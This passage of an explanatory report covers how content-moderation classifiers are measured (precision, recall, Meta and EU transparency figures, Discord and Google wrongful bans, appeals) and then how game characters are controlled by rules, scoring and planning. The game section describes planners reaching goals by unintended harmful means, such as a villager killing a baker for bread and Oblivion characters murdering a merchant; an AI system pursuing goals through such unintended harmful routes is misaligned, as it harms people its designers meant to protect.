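| Precision | about 47% | about 88% |

Precision also depends heavily on the base rate. With the lower threshold, precision would be about 90% if 5% of posts broke the rules, but only 8% if 0.05% did. It would be over 99% on a test collection that was half hateful, like those Hartmann and colleagues used. A classifier can therefore do well in tests and still be wrong about most of the chess comments it flags.

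Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is even less informative when violations are rare. The forum's filter is 99.45% accurate with the lower threshold, but a filter that flagged nothing would be 99.5% accurate.

### What each threshold costs

Raising the threshold keeps 44,775 harmless posts from being flagged but lets through another 10,000 violations. This helps the people who wrote the harmless posts at the expense of those whom the violating posts threaten, insult or defraud. If staff check every flag, they also review 39,975 posts instead of 94,750.

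The higher threshold does less harm overall only if missing a violation is less than about 4.5 times as bad as flagging a harmless post (44,775 divided by 10,000). That may be true of crude jokes but is hardly true of death threats, so a service has good reason to set different thresholds for different rules. It can also use both thresholds for one rule, like the cookery forum that banned weapons. Reviewers would then check only the 54,775 posts that score between the two, of which 10,000 would be violations.

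Moving the threshold can't reduce both kinds of error at once, because the scores of harmless and prohibited posts overlap. If the family marketplace's classifier scores the woman with the hair dryer at 0.9 and the rifle in the snow at 0.4, no threshold will remove the rifle and keep the hair dryer. A better model would score the rifle higher and the hair dryer lower. On the forum, a model with 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.04% would miss 2,500 violations and flag 3,980 harmless posts. Both numbers are lower than the old model's at either threshold.

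A company that reports fewer wrongful removals may have improved its model or merely raised its threshold. Outsiders can't tell which unless they also know how many violations it missed.

### Meta's figures for wrongful removals

In December 2024 Meta was removing millions of items a day. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), one to two in every ten of these removals may have been mistakes, which would mean a precision of 80% to 90%. These figures exclude action against large-scale spam attacks.

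In January 2025 Meta announced that it would allow more speech. It switched off some error-prone systems while it worked on them, gave other classifiers more information, raised thresholds and sometimes required several reviews before a removal. Meta reported that by the end of March it had halved its mistakes in the United States, but it did not report how much each step contributed. Better information can improve a model, whereas a higher threshold prevents some wrongful removals but misses more violations. Meta also acted on less content in a range of policy areas, and a company that halves its removals will halve its wrongful removals even if its precision stays the same.

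Meta first published precision, the share of removals that were correct, for the third quarter of 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram, so about one removal in ten was wrong. Meta also reported these mistakes as less than 0.1% of everything people posted. That percentage is close to a false-positive rate, because nearly all posts are harmless. It would be small even if most removals were wrong, since Meta removes less than 1% of posts.

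Meta estimates precision by having people label a sample of removed items. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may label an item, with a third to break ties. If precision were 90%, the sampling error for a random sample of 10,000 removals would usually be no more than 0.6 percentage points. Labelling mistakes could move the estimate further. The labellers apply Meta's own policies, so the figure measures only the execution gap. It also covers decisions by human reviewers, so it is not the precision of the filters alone.

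In its explanation, Meta writes that a precision of 98% to 99% means that 9,800 to 9,900 of every 10,000 items were "incorrectly identified as violating". That would be a precision of 1% to 2%. Meta must have meant "correctly", the word it later uses for the same numbers.

According to Nightingale in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*, Meta's enforcement report for that quarter gave totals of upwards of 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. Meta's summary of the quarter does not include these totals, but they are consistent with its percentages. They would imply about 365 million removals on Facebook at 90% precision and about 125 million on Instagram at 87%. The false positives on both platforms together come to about 570,000 wrongful removals a day.

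Meta calculates such totals by estimating the mistakes in each policy area separately and adding them up, not from its overall precision (*False Positive Volume*, 2025). Suppose it removed 300 million items as spam with 95% precision and 8 million as incitement to violence with 70% precision. It would have made 15 million mistakes about spam and 2.4 million about incitement. Applying the overall precision of about 94% to the incitement removals would give only about 450,000 mistakes. A single figure for a whole platform can therefore hide poor performance on a rule that accounts for few removals. Such a figure is also harder to compare with the one from December 2024, because Meta's later totals seem to include at least some spam. If spam is easier to recognise than other violations, including more of it would raise precision without any filter improving.

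In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for what Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) calls "a very brief period". Meta did not say how long the period lasted or how many posts the bug affected. By the end of June 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

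### What people still see

Meta reports the violations its filters miss as prevalence, the estimated share of content views that are of violating content. A prevalence of 0.07% means seven in every 10,000 views. The table shows Meta's figures for mistakes alongside the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook.

| Period | Mistaken removals | Prevalence of violent and graphic content | Meta's explanation for the change in prevalence |
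|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 10–20% of removals, without spam attacks | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | Number halved in the United States | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Under 10% on Facebook, under 13% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the reviewers who label samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Steady rate, apart from the bug | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection technology |
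| Second quarter of 2026 | About 9% on Facebook, 8% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Prevalence in this category roughly tripled in 18 months, although in each report Meta described prevalence as stable in most categories. Meta acknowledged that reducing wrongful removals left more violent content up in early 2025. But the table doesn't show how much of the total rise this caused, because the reviewers' labelling also changed.

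Facebook's figures for nudity and sexual activity look more like the effect of a better model. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, prevalence fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credits the drop to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. Overall precision did not fall noticeably. But Meta announced in March that it would also start using AI to measure prevalence, so it may not have measured the two quarters in the same way.

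Prevalence can't be converted into recall. It rises when people post more violations, even if the filter catches the same share of them, and it gives more weight to posts that more people see. One missed video with a million views counts as much as a million missed posts with one view each. In 2019 outside experts asked Facebook (now Meta) to also estimate the share of posts that break its rules. Facebook's *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (2019) explains why the company's existing samples could not provide this estimate. A few posts receive most of the views, the sampling favours posts that people are likely to see, and Facebook may remove a violating post before anyone samples it. The company would have needed a separate labelling project, which it did not consider a priority.

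Prevalence also depends on what the rules prohibit. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. If Meta's rules now allow many of these comments, the allowed comments do not count towards prevalence, and removing one would count as a false positive. Meta's prevalence figures could then stay steady while users saw much more abuse.

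### Why appeals and removals are poor substitutes

In one quarter of late 2024, Meta took action on 66.6 million items for nudity or sexual activity, about twice as many as in the previous quarter. *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, by Davy, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, uses this case to show how little can be learned from such counts. Users might have posted more pornography, or the filters might have become better at finding it or started to remove more harmless pictures. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number of successful ones more than doubled. Davy concludes that wrongful removals probably rose to some extent. The size of the rise can't be determined from the counts, because many people never appeal and some groups appeal more readily than others.

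Suppose a service removes 1,000 posts from each of two groups and is wrong about 100 in each. If users successfully appeal half of the wrongful removals in one group but only a tenth in the other, the service will restore 50 posts for the first group and ten for the second. Judging by restored posts, it would seem to make five times as many mistakes about the group that complains more. The same problem affects the figure in the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), which counts decisions that platforms reversed but not the errors they didn't correct.

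Appeals against removals can't be used to estimate recall, because they concern only posts that the service took down. A company also has to search for violations among the posts it left up, which takes a lot of work when violations are rare. With the lower threshold, the forum leaves about 9.9 million posts unflagged, and 5,000 of them break the rules. A random sample of 10,000 of these posts would contain about five violations, from which the owners could conclude only that recall was probably between 80% and 97%. A sample of 10,000 flagged posts would give them precision to within about one percentage point. This difference in effort may be one reason Meta's global reports include precision but not recall.

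Davy distinguishes operational metrics, which count posts, removals and appeals, from evaluation metrics, which need a person to judge whether decisions were right. The experts who advised Facebook in 2019 drew a similar distinction when they asked the company to publish accuracy rates and warned that reversals on appeal "should not stand in as the sole public metric of accuracy". Plumb (2019), in *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*, responded for Facebook that the company would publish the number of posts people appealed and the number it restored.

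On accuracy, Facebook objected that a correct decision is hard to define because reasonable people disagree about whether some "ambiguous" posts break its rules. The water pistol and the dagger tattoo on the family marketplace are examples. But a company can report how much the ambiguous posts matter. If 850 of 1,000 removed posts clearly broke the rules, 50 clearly did not and 100 were ambiguous, precision was between 85% and 95%. Facebook was looking for a measure that would hold up whether or not it included ambiguous posts. Davy notes that the company already used accuracy measures internally, and when it published precision in December 2025, it dealt with disagreements by asking a third person.

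### The first harmonised EU reports

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. Davy called the information companies had published under this rule "essentially meaningless". The EU has since introduced a common template. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations* required platforms to start collecting data for it on 1 July 2025.

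Under the template, which the legal database Lexaris reproduces, platforms must report the accuracy, precision and recall of automatic removals, and the largest platforms must break these figures down by language. Platforms must also report how much prohibited content people see, for example as a share of views. The template does not prescribe how to draw samples or calculate the results, but each company must describe its own method.

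Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the first results from eight platforms, covering the second half of 2025. The first three columns of numbers below are the platforms' own. The last follows from them by arithmetic. If *A* is accuracy and *P* is precision, the share of items in the test that broke the rules must be

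*p* = (1 − *A*) / [(1 − *r*) + *r*(1/*P* − 1)],

provided that the company calculated all three figures from the same items.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | about 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | roughly 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | roughly 75% |
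| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | over 100% (impossible) |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| YouTube | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |

Facebook could report 100% accuracy while missing nearly half of all violations because violations were rare and the company evidently rounded the figure. TikTok's reported recall is far higher, but about 96% of the items in the data behind it seem to have been violations, whereas TikTok removes about 0.5% of uploads. TikTok may have tested its filters mainly on videos it had already flagged. Such a test would leave out most unnoticed violations, so the table does not show that TikTok catches a larger share of violations than Facebook.

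YouTube's recall would mean its automated systems missed 9,985 of every 10,000 violations. For advertisements, the company reported a recall of 99.96%. This gap may come from what YouTube counted as a violation or an automatic decision, rather than from the filters themselves. Snapchat's figures cannot all describe the same set of decisions, because a filter with 94% precision and 95% recall must be at least about 89% accurate. The figures might be averages over different countries or types of content.

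The breakdown by language was also incomplete. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages. LinkedIn covered 22 and X seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither. Snapchat said it generally does not track the language of posts. Figures for Belgium, which has three official languages, cannot show whether a filter works worse in one of them.

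Platforms must also send the EU a record of each moderation decision for a public database. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) explains that the database and the reports now use the same categories, so that anyone can compare them. When Trujillo and colleagues compared them, they found large discrepancies. YouTube reported 29.95 million actions taken on its own initiative against user content for breaking its terms, but the database contained only 170,000. Snapchat reported 19.79 million, compared with 690,000 in the database. Facebook's totals were much closer, with 171.81 million reported and 183.87 million in the database.

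The two sources also differ on how much moderation is automated. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. X marked almost all of its decisions as made without automation, which the researchers consider implausible because X made practically all of them on the day the post appeared.

Trujillo and colleagues conclude that people should not use the data for large comparisons without further checks. They recommend that software test each report against the template's requirements before publication. Software that also checked whether the reported accuracy, precision and recall could all be true together would have rejected Snapchat's figures.

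## From an automated flag to a removed post or banned account

A wrong flag does no harm until a service acts on it. The penalty, the staff review, the notice to the user and the appeal can each correct the filter's mistake or add a new one.

Suppose the family marketplace's classifier mistakes the woman's hair dryer for a gun. The table shows what should happen to her at each step and what can go wrong.

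| Step | What should happen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | The marketplace hides the photograph until somebody has checked it | It bans her account immediately |
| Review | A moderator sees a hair dryer and clears her | A moderator glances at the picture and confirms the flag, or clears her but the penalty stays |
| Notice | She learns which photograph and which rule caused the trouble | She learns only that she posted "harmful content" |
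| Appeal | Someone new considers the picture and her explanation | The same classifier scores the same picture and rejects her again |

A fault in one step can weaken the next. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 1,000 people for a ban and reviewers clear 900 of them. If half of the remaining 100 appeal and four-fifths of those appeals succeed, 60 innocent people stay banned. If the ban notice is so vague that only 20 of the 100 appeal, 84 stay banned, even though the filter's accuracy has not changed.

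### How Discord banned people its staff had cleared

In July 2026 Discord apologised for wrongly banning accounts over images of chessboards and other harmless pictures. Its software flags uploads that are similar enough to known harmful material. GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026) quotes the company's explanation. Discord knew that such matching produces false positives, so it intended the software to pause a user's uploads while staff reviewed the flagged item. A bug made the software ban the account instead. Staff then cleared the accounts, but the same bug stopped the software from lifting the bans automatically.

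Discord's support team said the bug had affected about 8,200 accounts from May until about the end of June, and about 200 more over the first weekend of July. Stanislav Vishnevskiy, the company's chief technology officer, put the earlier number at about 8,000. He said that grid-like pictures, such as chessboards and *Minecraft* inventory screens, had caused the 200 weekend bans, and that "other benign images" had caused the rest. Most news coverage was about the grids, which had caused the smaller share of the bans.

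The incident combined two errors. The matching system treated a chessboard as similar to something harmful, and a bug in the enforcement system banned users before anyone reviewed their uploads. Discord did not disclose how it measures similarity or which entries the pictures resembled, so outsiders can't tell why the false match happened. A wrong match was supposed to pause the user's uploads temporarily. The bug would still have banned people before review if the matching had been perfect, but all of them would have posted known harmful material, and perhaps nobody would have noticed.

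Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) describes it as hard to imagine that a reviewer would decide a *Minecraft* inventory deserved a ban. According to Discord, no reviewer did; the reviewers made the right decision, but the software failed to carry it out.

Discord admitted that it should have caught the problem sooner. A daily count of accounts still banned after staff had cleared them would have revealed the fault quickly, since that number should always be close to zero. An overall error rate would not have helped much, because 8,400 accounts are only about one in 24,000 of Discord's more than 200 million monthly users.

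In *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*, Dellinger (2026) reports one user's claim that Discord permanently suspended them for child sexual abuse material after they posted a *Minecraft* screenshot. Discord announced on X that it had restored everyone affected, but other users attached a note to the announcement disputing this.

### When the reviewer agrees with the software

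Human review did not help a San Francisco father called Mark in the New York Times article *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022). In February 2021 his young son had a painful swelling in the groin. A nurse asked for photographs before a video consultation, and a doctor used them to diagnose the problem and prescribe antibiotics. Mark's phone had automatically copied the pictures to Google's servers, where a classifier built to recognise new abuse images flagged them.

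Google's procedure called for a moderator to check such a flag before the company acted. Google disabled Mark's account two days after he took the photographs. It also reported him to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes such reports to the police.

The later steps made things worse:

- **Penalty.** Mark lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photographs. His phone contract was also with Google, so he lost his number and could no longer receive the security codes for his accounts elsewhere.
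- **Notice.** Google told him that he had posted "harmful content" that might be illegal. A link led to a list of possible reasons, from which he had to guess.
- **Appeal.** Mark explained the infection. A few days later Google refused to restore the account and gave no reason.

The San Francisco police obtained the contents of the account and concluded that no crime had occurred. The investigator had tried to contact Mark, but his phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark appealed again with the police report, and Google refused again. The newspaper found a second father, in Houston, whose photographs for a paediatrician led to the same result within a day of Mark's. The police cleared him too, but he didn't get his account back either.

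It is less clear that the moderator made a mistake here than it was with the chessboards. The reporter saw Mark's photographs and found the decision to flag them understandable, because only their purpose made them innocent. Carissa Byrne Hessick, a law professor who studies these crimes, agreed with the police that medical images are not abuse material. Google said its reviewers had seen no rash or redness. It had also found an older video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman, which Mark thought was probably a family moment he had filmed one morning.

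Missing context explains only part of this. A moderator looking at one photograph could not know that a nurse had asked for it. But Mark's appeal supplied that fact, and the police reached the opposite conclusion from Google from the same account. TechSpot's *Google refuses to reinstate account after it flagged medical images* adds that paediatricians train Google's reviewers to look for problems such as rashes, but the company doesn't consult medical experts on individual cases. Asking the boy's doctor could have settled the question about the photographs, but not about the video.

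In *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material*, Google claims "an incredibly low false positive rate" when it compares uploads with confirmed abuse images. That claim doesn't apply to Mark's case, because his photographs were new and a different method flagged them.

In December 2022, Google began letting users give more context when they appeal, Hill (2022) reported in *Google changes its appeals process for accounts flagged as containing CSAM* (child sexual abuse material). *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images*, a blog post from January 2023, quotes Hill's article on a mother in Colorado whose nine-year-old had used her old phone to upload a video of himself dancing without clothes. It took her weeks to find out why she had lost her account, and Google refused to reconsider. It restored the account after four months, once the New York Times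 had raised the case, but did not tell her.

Google now says that people review all newly identified abuse material before the company acts, that it may restrict some products or issue a warning when a full ban would be excessive, and that users can appeal twice. The smaller penalties could have spared Mark much of the harm, but human review would have changed nothing because his case had already gone through it.

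### Meta's bans and the Oversight Board

During 2025 many users of Instagram and Facebook complained that Meta had banned them for no reason, and many blamed AI. Meta admitted that a technical error had suspended some Facebook groups and said it was fixing the problem, but denied that the problem was wider. Neither the complaints nor the denial shows how many bans were wrong. Meta's overall precision of about 90% doesn't show this either, because it measures removed items, and an account may be banned after one removal or many.

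Meta set up the Oversight Board to review its moderation decisions. The Board's first decision about a permanent ban was *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*, published on 4 June 2026. The banned Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers and had twice posted a picture of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board agreed with the ban but criticized how Meta had reached the decision and how it treats banned users in general.

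In this case, Meta had first missed violations and did not promptly review either threat. The journalist had to complain to people she knew at the company, and after a first internal review it removed only a sexual insult. A second review found the threats, which led to the ban. The Board noted that somebody without contacts at Meta would have had no recourse.

Meta can permanently ban an account for a single violation that is serious enough, or for accumulating strikes up to a limit. Strikes expire after a year. The Board found Meta's explanations of these rules hard to follow and partly contradictory. On one page, Meta said a user may lose the ability to post for 30 days after five strikes, and on another it said ten.

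Instagram also had few penalties between a warning and a ban. Meta does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules, but only stops them from broadcasting live, a feature open to users with more than 1,000 followers. The banned account had received this penalty ten times, seven of them for 30 days, and kept posting.

Strikes give some protection against random errors, since a harmless user is unlikely to suffer several in a year. They protect people much less when the filter repeatedly makes the same mistake. If a museum posts a Bronze Age sword every week and the filter removes every one as a weapon, the museum will soon reach the limit, and the system will record it as a persistent offender. Platformer's *Inside Discord’s reform movement for banned users* reports that Discord's staff noticed another weakness when they reviewed the company's warnings and suspensions.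 A simple three-strikes policy gives minor and major violations the same penalty. Such policies appeal to companies partly because software can issue the strikes, decide the appeals and ban the accounts without human involvement.

The Board received more than 750 public comments that met its terms, largely from people who had lost accounts. Many wrote that Meta had accused them of child sexual exploitation although they had posted nothing of the kind. Others described appeals that failed within moments. People with a grievance are the most likely to comment, and the Board called many of these experiences anecdotal. Still, the comments show that users mostly feel they lack a reason they can understand and a person who will consider their reply.

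The Board's principles for account bans address both complaints. Companies should tell users which rule they broke, whether automation played a part and how to appeal, and should let them explain themselves in writing. The Board wrote that an appeal is not effective if it runs "the same decision through the same automated process". *Meta's Oversight Board says account bans lack due process, transparency* (2026), a news report, presents some of these principles as recommendations to Meta, but the Board made no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot.

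### What an outside reviewer found

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can take a dispute with a platform to an independent body. One of these is Appeals Centre Europe, which covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. Its staff look at the content and decide whether the platform followed its own rules. Appeals Centre Europe made more than 10,200 decisions from April 2025 to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

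The Centre decided 7,378 cases for the user by default, without reviewing the content. It may do this when a platform does not send the content within 30 days. These decisions show that the platform failed to cooperate, but they are no evidence that its moderation was wrong. The Centre reviewed the content in the other 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 1,714, or 59%. Including the default decisions would raise the share decided against the platform to 88%.

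| Subject of the dispute | Cases reviewed | Platform wrong, in the Centre's view | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| Content left up | Over 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |
| Suspended accounts | Under 150 | 35% | Roughly 5,000 |

In the disputes that reached the Centre, the platforms were too strict about restricted goods and services and, for the most part, too lenient about hate speech. On restricted goods and services, the Centre disagreed with 65 of 100 removals but with none of 19 decisions to leave something up. On hate speech, it disagreed with 35 of 77 removals and with 1,006 of 1,433 decisions to leave a post up.

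These percentages cover only the decisions people chose to dispute, so none of them is a platform's error rate. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and 90% of the removals are correct. If users take one in 100 of the wrong removals to the Centre, and one in 1,000 of the correct ones, the Centre will receive 1,000 justified complaints and 900 unjustified ones. It would disagree with the platform in 53% of cases, although only 10% of the removals were wrong.

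The disputes about posts left up are just as selective. Three organisations that campaign against hate speech or monitor it submitted more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases, and the Centre agreed with them 68% of the time. The rate for everyone else's cases about posts left up works out at a little under 60%. The organisations were looking for violations that the platforms had missed, so their cases are useful for finding weak spots but can't show how common they are. The vast majority of the disputes from one of them, the Slovak group digiQ, concerned hate speech in Slovak, and the Centre found violations in 84% of those it reviewed.

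The platforms also affect the sample, since the Centre can normally review only the content they send. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. If those cases were unusually clear, the 35% could be far too low for suspensions in general. DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* reports that another dispute body, User Rights, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings. Comparing that with the Appeals Centre's 59% would require knowing how many of User Rights' findings were based on a review of the content.

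Even a successful dispute may change nothing, because the decisions are not binding. Facebook removed a Czech photographer's artistic nude and restored it about three months after the photographer complained. But the Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the three organisations' cases and knew of only a handful that had been carried out. The Centre also does not accept disputes about child sexual abuse material, so it could not have helped Mark or the users who told the Oversight Board that Meta had falsely accused them.

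### What human review can fix

Human reviewers are good at catching mistakes that are obvious from the item itself. Discord's staff, for example, recognised thousands of harmless images that the software had flagged. According to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, platforms also reversed about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested through internal complaint systems, though software may have made some of those roughly 50 million reversals.

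The volume of flags limits how much people can review. TikTok removed about two million videos a day in early 2026. At that rate, the number of videos it removes in two minutes matches the number of cases the Appeals Centre reviewed in a year. The Centre took 65 days on average to decide a case. A platform's own moderators are faster and far more numerous, but they can't review two million videos a day as closely.

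Large volumes also leave little time for each case. In 2021 the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received 29.3 million reports, or about 80,000 a day, and had 40 analysts. To look at every report, each analyst would have had to review 2,000 a day, or one about every 14 seconds in an eight-hour shift. An analyst can recognize a chessboard in less time than that, but needs much longer to read a father's messages to a doctor. The analysts instead concentrated on images that nobody had reported before, which made sense for finding new victims but meant that they reviewed cases like Mark's first.

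Reviewers may also defer to the machine, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. It is hard to detect from their decisions, because a reviewer who agrees after careful thought records the same decision as one who agrees without thinking. Google's reviewers confirmed almost 99% of the automatic flags for known abuse material in the EU in 2023, so someone who approved every flag without looking would nearly always have reached the same decision as they did.

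The Google cases are consistent with reviewers deferring to the classifier, but they don't prove it. Google restored the Colorado mother's account after a newspaper asked about it, which suggests that little new thought had gone into the earlier refusal. Mark's second appeal failed even though it included a police report. But Google gave specific reasons for its view in his case, and the later reviewers may have been deferring to their colleagues more than to the classifier.

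A service can measure how much reviewers defer to the classifier by mixing pictures known to be harmless into the review queue, some flagged and some not. If reviewers clear 98% of the unflagged pictures but only 85% of the flagged ones, the flag is influencing them. The service could then hide the classifier's verdict or have a second person decide independently. Either remedy takes staff time, which the Oversight Board's principles suggest using first on borderline cases, and especially on violations for which a single mistake means losing the whole account.

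## Game characters run by rules, planning and training

Designers have four main ways of controlling what a game character does without using a language model. The methods differ in how much of the behaviour a person writes and how much the software works out.

| Method | What the designer writes | What the software works out |
|---|---|---|
| State machine or behaviour tree | Every behaviour, and the conditions for switching to it | Which conditions are true at the moment |
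| Scoring | The possible actions, and a formula for the value of each | Which action has the highest score |
| Planning | A goal, and what each action requires, changes and costs | Which sequence of actions reaches the goal |
| Training by reward | A reward, practice levels, and what the character can observe and do | The behaviour itself |

### Rules written in advance

Suppose a game has a villager who needs to eat. A state machine gives him a list of states, such as "working", "buying bread" and "eating", and a rule for each change between states. He might stop working and go to buy bread when his hunger reaches 60 out of 100.

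A behaviour tree arranges similar rules by priority. The software starts at the top and runs the first branch whose condition is true. The villager flees if someone is attacking him. If no one is, he buys bread when he is hungry and can pay. Otherwise he works.

Designers can trace everything this villager does to a rule they wrote, so most of his failures come from situations they forgot. If he is starving but has no money, he will go on working, because the tree has no branch for that case. He may also keep switching between tasks. If he starts eating when his hunger reaches 60 and stops as soon as it drops below 60, he will take one bite, walk back to the field and return to eat a minute later. Designers can prevent this with two thresholds, so that he starts eating at 60 and stops at 20.

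State machines also become hard to manage as they grow. Ten states allow 90 switches from one to another (10 × 9), and 20 states allow 380. The designer has to decide which of these should happen and when.

### Scoring and the price of theft

With scoring, which game developers call utility AI, the designer writes a formula instead of a rule for each switch between actions. The software uses the formula to score every available action and picks the one that scores highest.

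Suppose the villager's formula takes the hunger an action would relieve and subtracts five points for each coin he spends and one for each minute he walks. A loaf relieves 70 points of hunger and costs four coins, and the bakery is ten minutes away. Working has a fixed score of 25.

| Action | Hunger relieved | Coins | Walking | Score | Score after adding a cost of 30 for theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
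| Buy bread | 70 | −20 | −10 | 40 | **40** |
| Steal bread | 70 | 0 | −10 | **60** | 30 |
| Keep working | | | | 25 | 25 |

At first the villager steals bread, although the designers didn't intend him to be a thief. They set no penalty for theft, so stealing a loaf scores better than buying one. When they add a term that subtracts 30 points for stealing, he buys the bread instead.

The new term solves the problem only while bread is cheap enough. If a loaf costs *c* coins, buying scores 60 − 5*c* and stealing scores 30, so the villager will steal whenever bread costs more than six coins. A player who bought up all the flour and doubled the price could make the whole village steal. A villager with no coins can't buy at all, and stealing (30) still beats working (25). The designers may accept that, since hungry people without money do sometimes steal. If they don't, they can remove theft from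 his list of actions.

They could instead make the penalty for stealing depend on the risk of getting caught. A 50% chance of losing 60 points gives the same penalty of 30. But at night, when nobody is watching, the penalty would fall to zero and even rich villagers would steal.

### Planning and the dead merchant in *Oblivion*

A planner needs a goal and a list of actions. For each action, the designer specifies what must be true beforehand, what changes afterwards and a numerical weight. The software then searches for the sequence of actions that reaches the goal with the lowest total weight. The shooter *F.E.A.R.* (2005) made this method well known among game developers.

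Suppose the villager has no money, and his goal is to have eaten. His actions are:

- earn coins in the field (cost 8);
- walk to the bakery (cost 2);
- buy a loaf, which requires coins (cost 1);
- take a loaf, which requires that the baker is not watching (cost 1);
- kill the baker, after which the baker is not watching (cost 5);
- eat, which requires a loaf (cost 1).

Earning coins, walking to the bakery, buying a loaf and eating it has a total action cost of 12. Walking to the bakery, killing the baker, taking a loaf and eating it has a total of 9, so the planner chooses the second plan. Each entry on the list is reasonable by itself, and no designer wrote that a hungry man should kill for bread, but the list doesn't account for the village's need for a baker tomorrow.

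Something similar reportedly happened during the development of *The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion*, Bethesda's 2006 role-playing game. GamesBeat's *Dimming the Radiant AI in Oblivion* describes the game's Radiant AI system, which imitates the effects of individual needs and scarce resources and gives each character a simple personality made up of a few changeable numbers. Designers set goals such as eating, and the characters partly worked out how to achieve them. Emil Pagliarulo, one of the designers, said that one quest required the player to meet a merchant who sold a fictional drug called skooma. In testing, the merchant was sometimes already dead because addicted characters who couldn't afford the drug had killed him for it.

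Bruce Nesmith, a designer who has since left Bethesda, told a story about a guard who chased a deer. FRVR's *Elder Scrolls designer explains that Radiant AI is an enormous investment* quotes him as saying, "That kinda stuff did happen." These are developers' anecdotes, not records of tests, and they may have been exaggerated in retelling. Nesmith told his in 2025, about 20 years after the events.

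These accounts are easier to believe because characters in the finished game still do milder things of the same kind. PC Gamer's *After hearing the king of funny Elder Scrolls clips* mentions elves who steal food when they are hungry and husbands who fight their wives' dogs. Bacon_, who makes popular videos of such scenes, told the magazine that one system reacts to another until the situation resolves, and that a viewer can usually work out why each character acted as it did.

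If the anecdotes are accurate, the software was working correctly, and the fault was a gap in the goals and costs it had been given. According to FRVR, when Bethesda's designers presented early plans for extending the system in the next game, *Skyrim*, the creative director Todd Howard asked whether they had any that didn't involve murder.

### Misspelt settings

A character can also behave badly because its software never receives a value that the designers set correctly. In the strategy game *Civilization VI*, a data file holds weights for how much computer-controlled leaders should value different resources. The forum member Baradar67 listed five of them in *Typos default yield bias yeild*: 25 for production, 20 for gold, 10 each for science and culture, and −25 for faith. All five names contained "YEILD" instead of "YIELD". Baradar67 found no other use of that spelling in the game, so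 the weights probably had no effect.

The developer, Firaxis, confirmed the mistake in a statement included in PC Gamer's *A typo in a Civilization 6 data file*. Firaxis said the mistake had a "minor impact on AI behavior" and promised a fix.

The best-known case of this kind is *Aliens: Colonial Marines*, a 2013 shooter with notoriously stupid enemies. In its original review, PC Gamer complained that the aliens got stuck on the ceiling, fell off walls and ran in circles. Engadget's *Did a single typo screw up the AI in 'Aliens* (2018) recounts how James Dickinson, a hobbyist modder of the game, reported a misspelling in one of its settings files in late 2017. One line was supposed to replace a piece of code with another that attaches a character to a "tether", but it spelled the word "Teather", so the game presumably could not find the replacement.

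For PC Gamer's *All this time, Aliens*, a writer confirmed the misspelling, corrected it and replayed the game. The aliens were considerably more aggressive and tracked him better. When he ran from one, which would normally have confused it, it stayed close behind. But he noticed less difference in some situations and could not tell how much of the clumsiness the typo had caused.

He also knew which version he was playing, so he may have seen improvements because he expected them. A better test would have many people play both versions without knowing which was which, and measure how long the aliens took to reach them. The typo certainly existed, but nobody in these reports measured its effect, and the *Civilization* case shows that a real typo may not matter much.

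Programs often ignore a name they don't recognise without displaying an error, so a wrong name in a settings file can go unnoticed for years. Checking before release that every name in the file refers to something in the game would catch these mistakes.

### The super-weapons of *Elite Dangerous*

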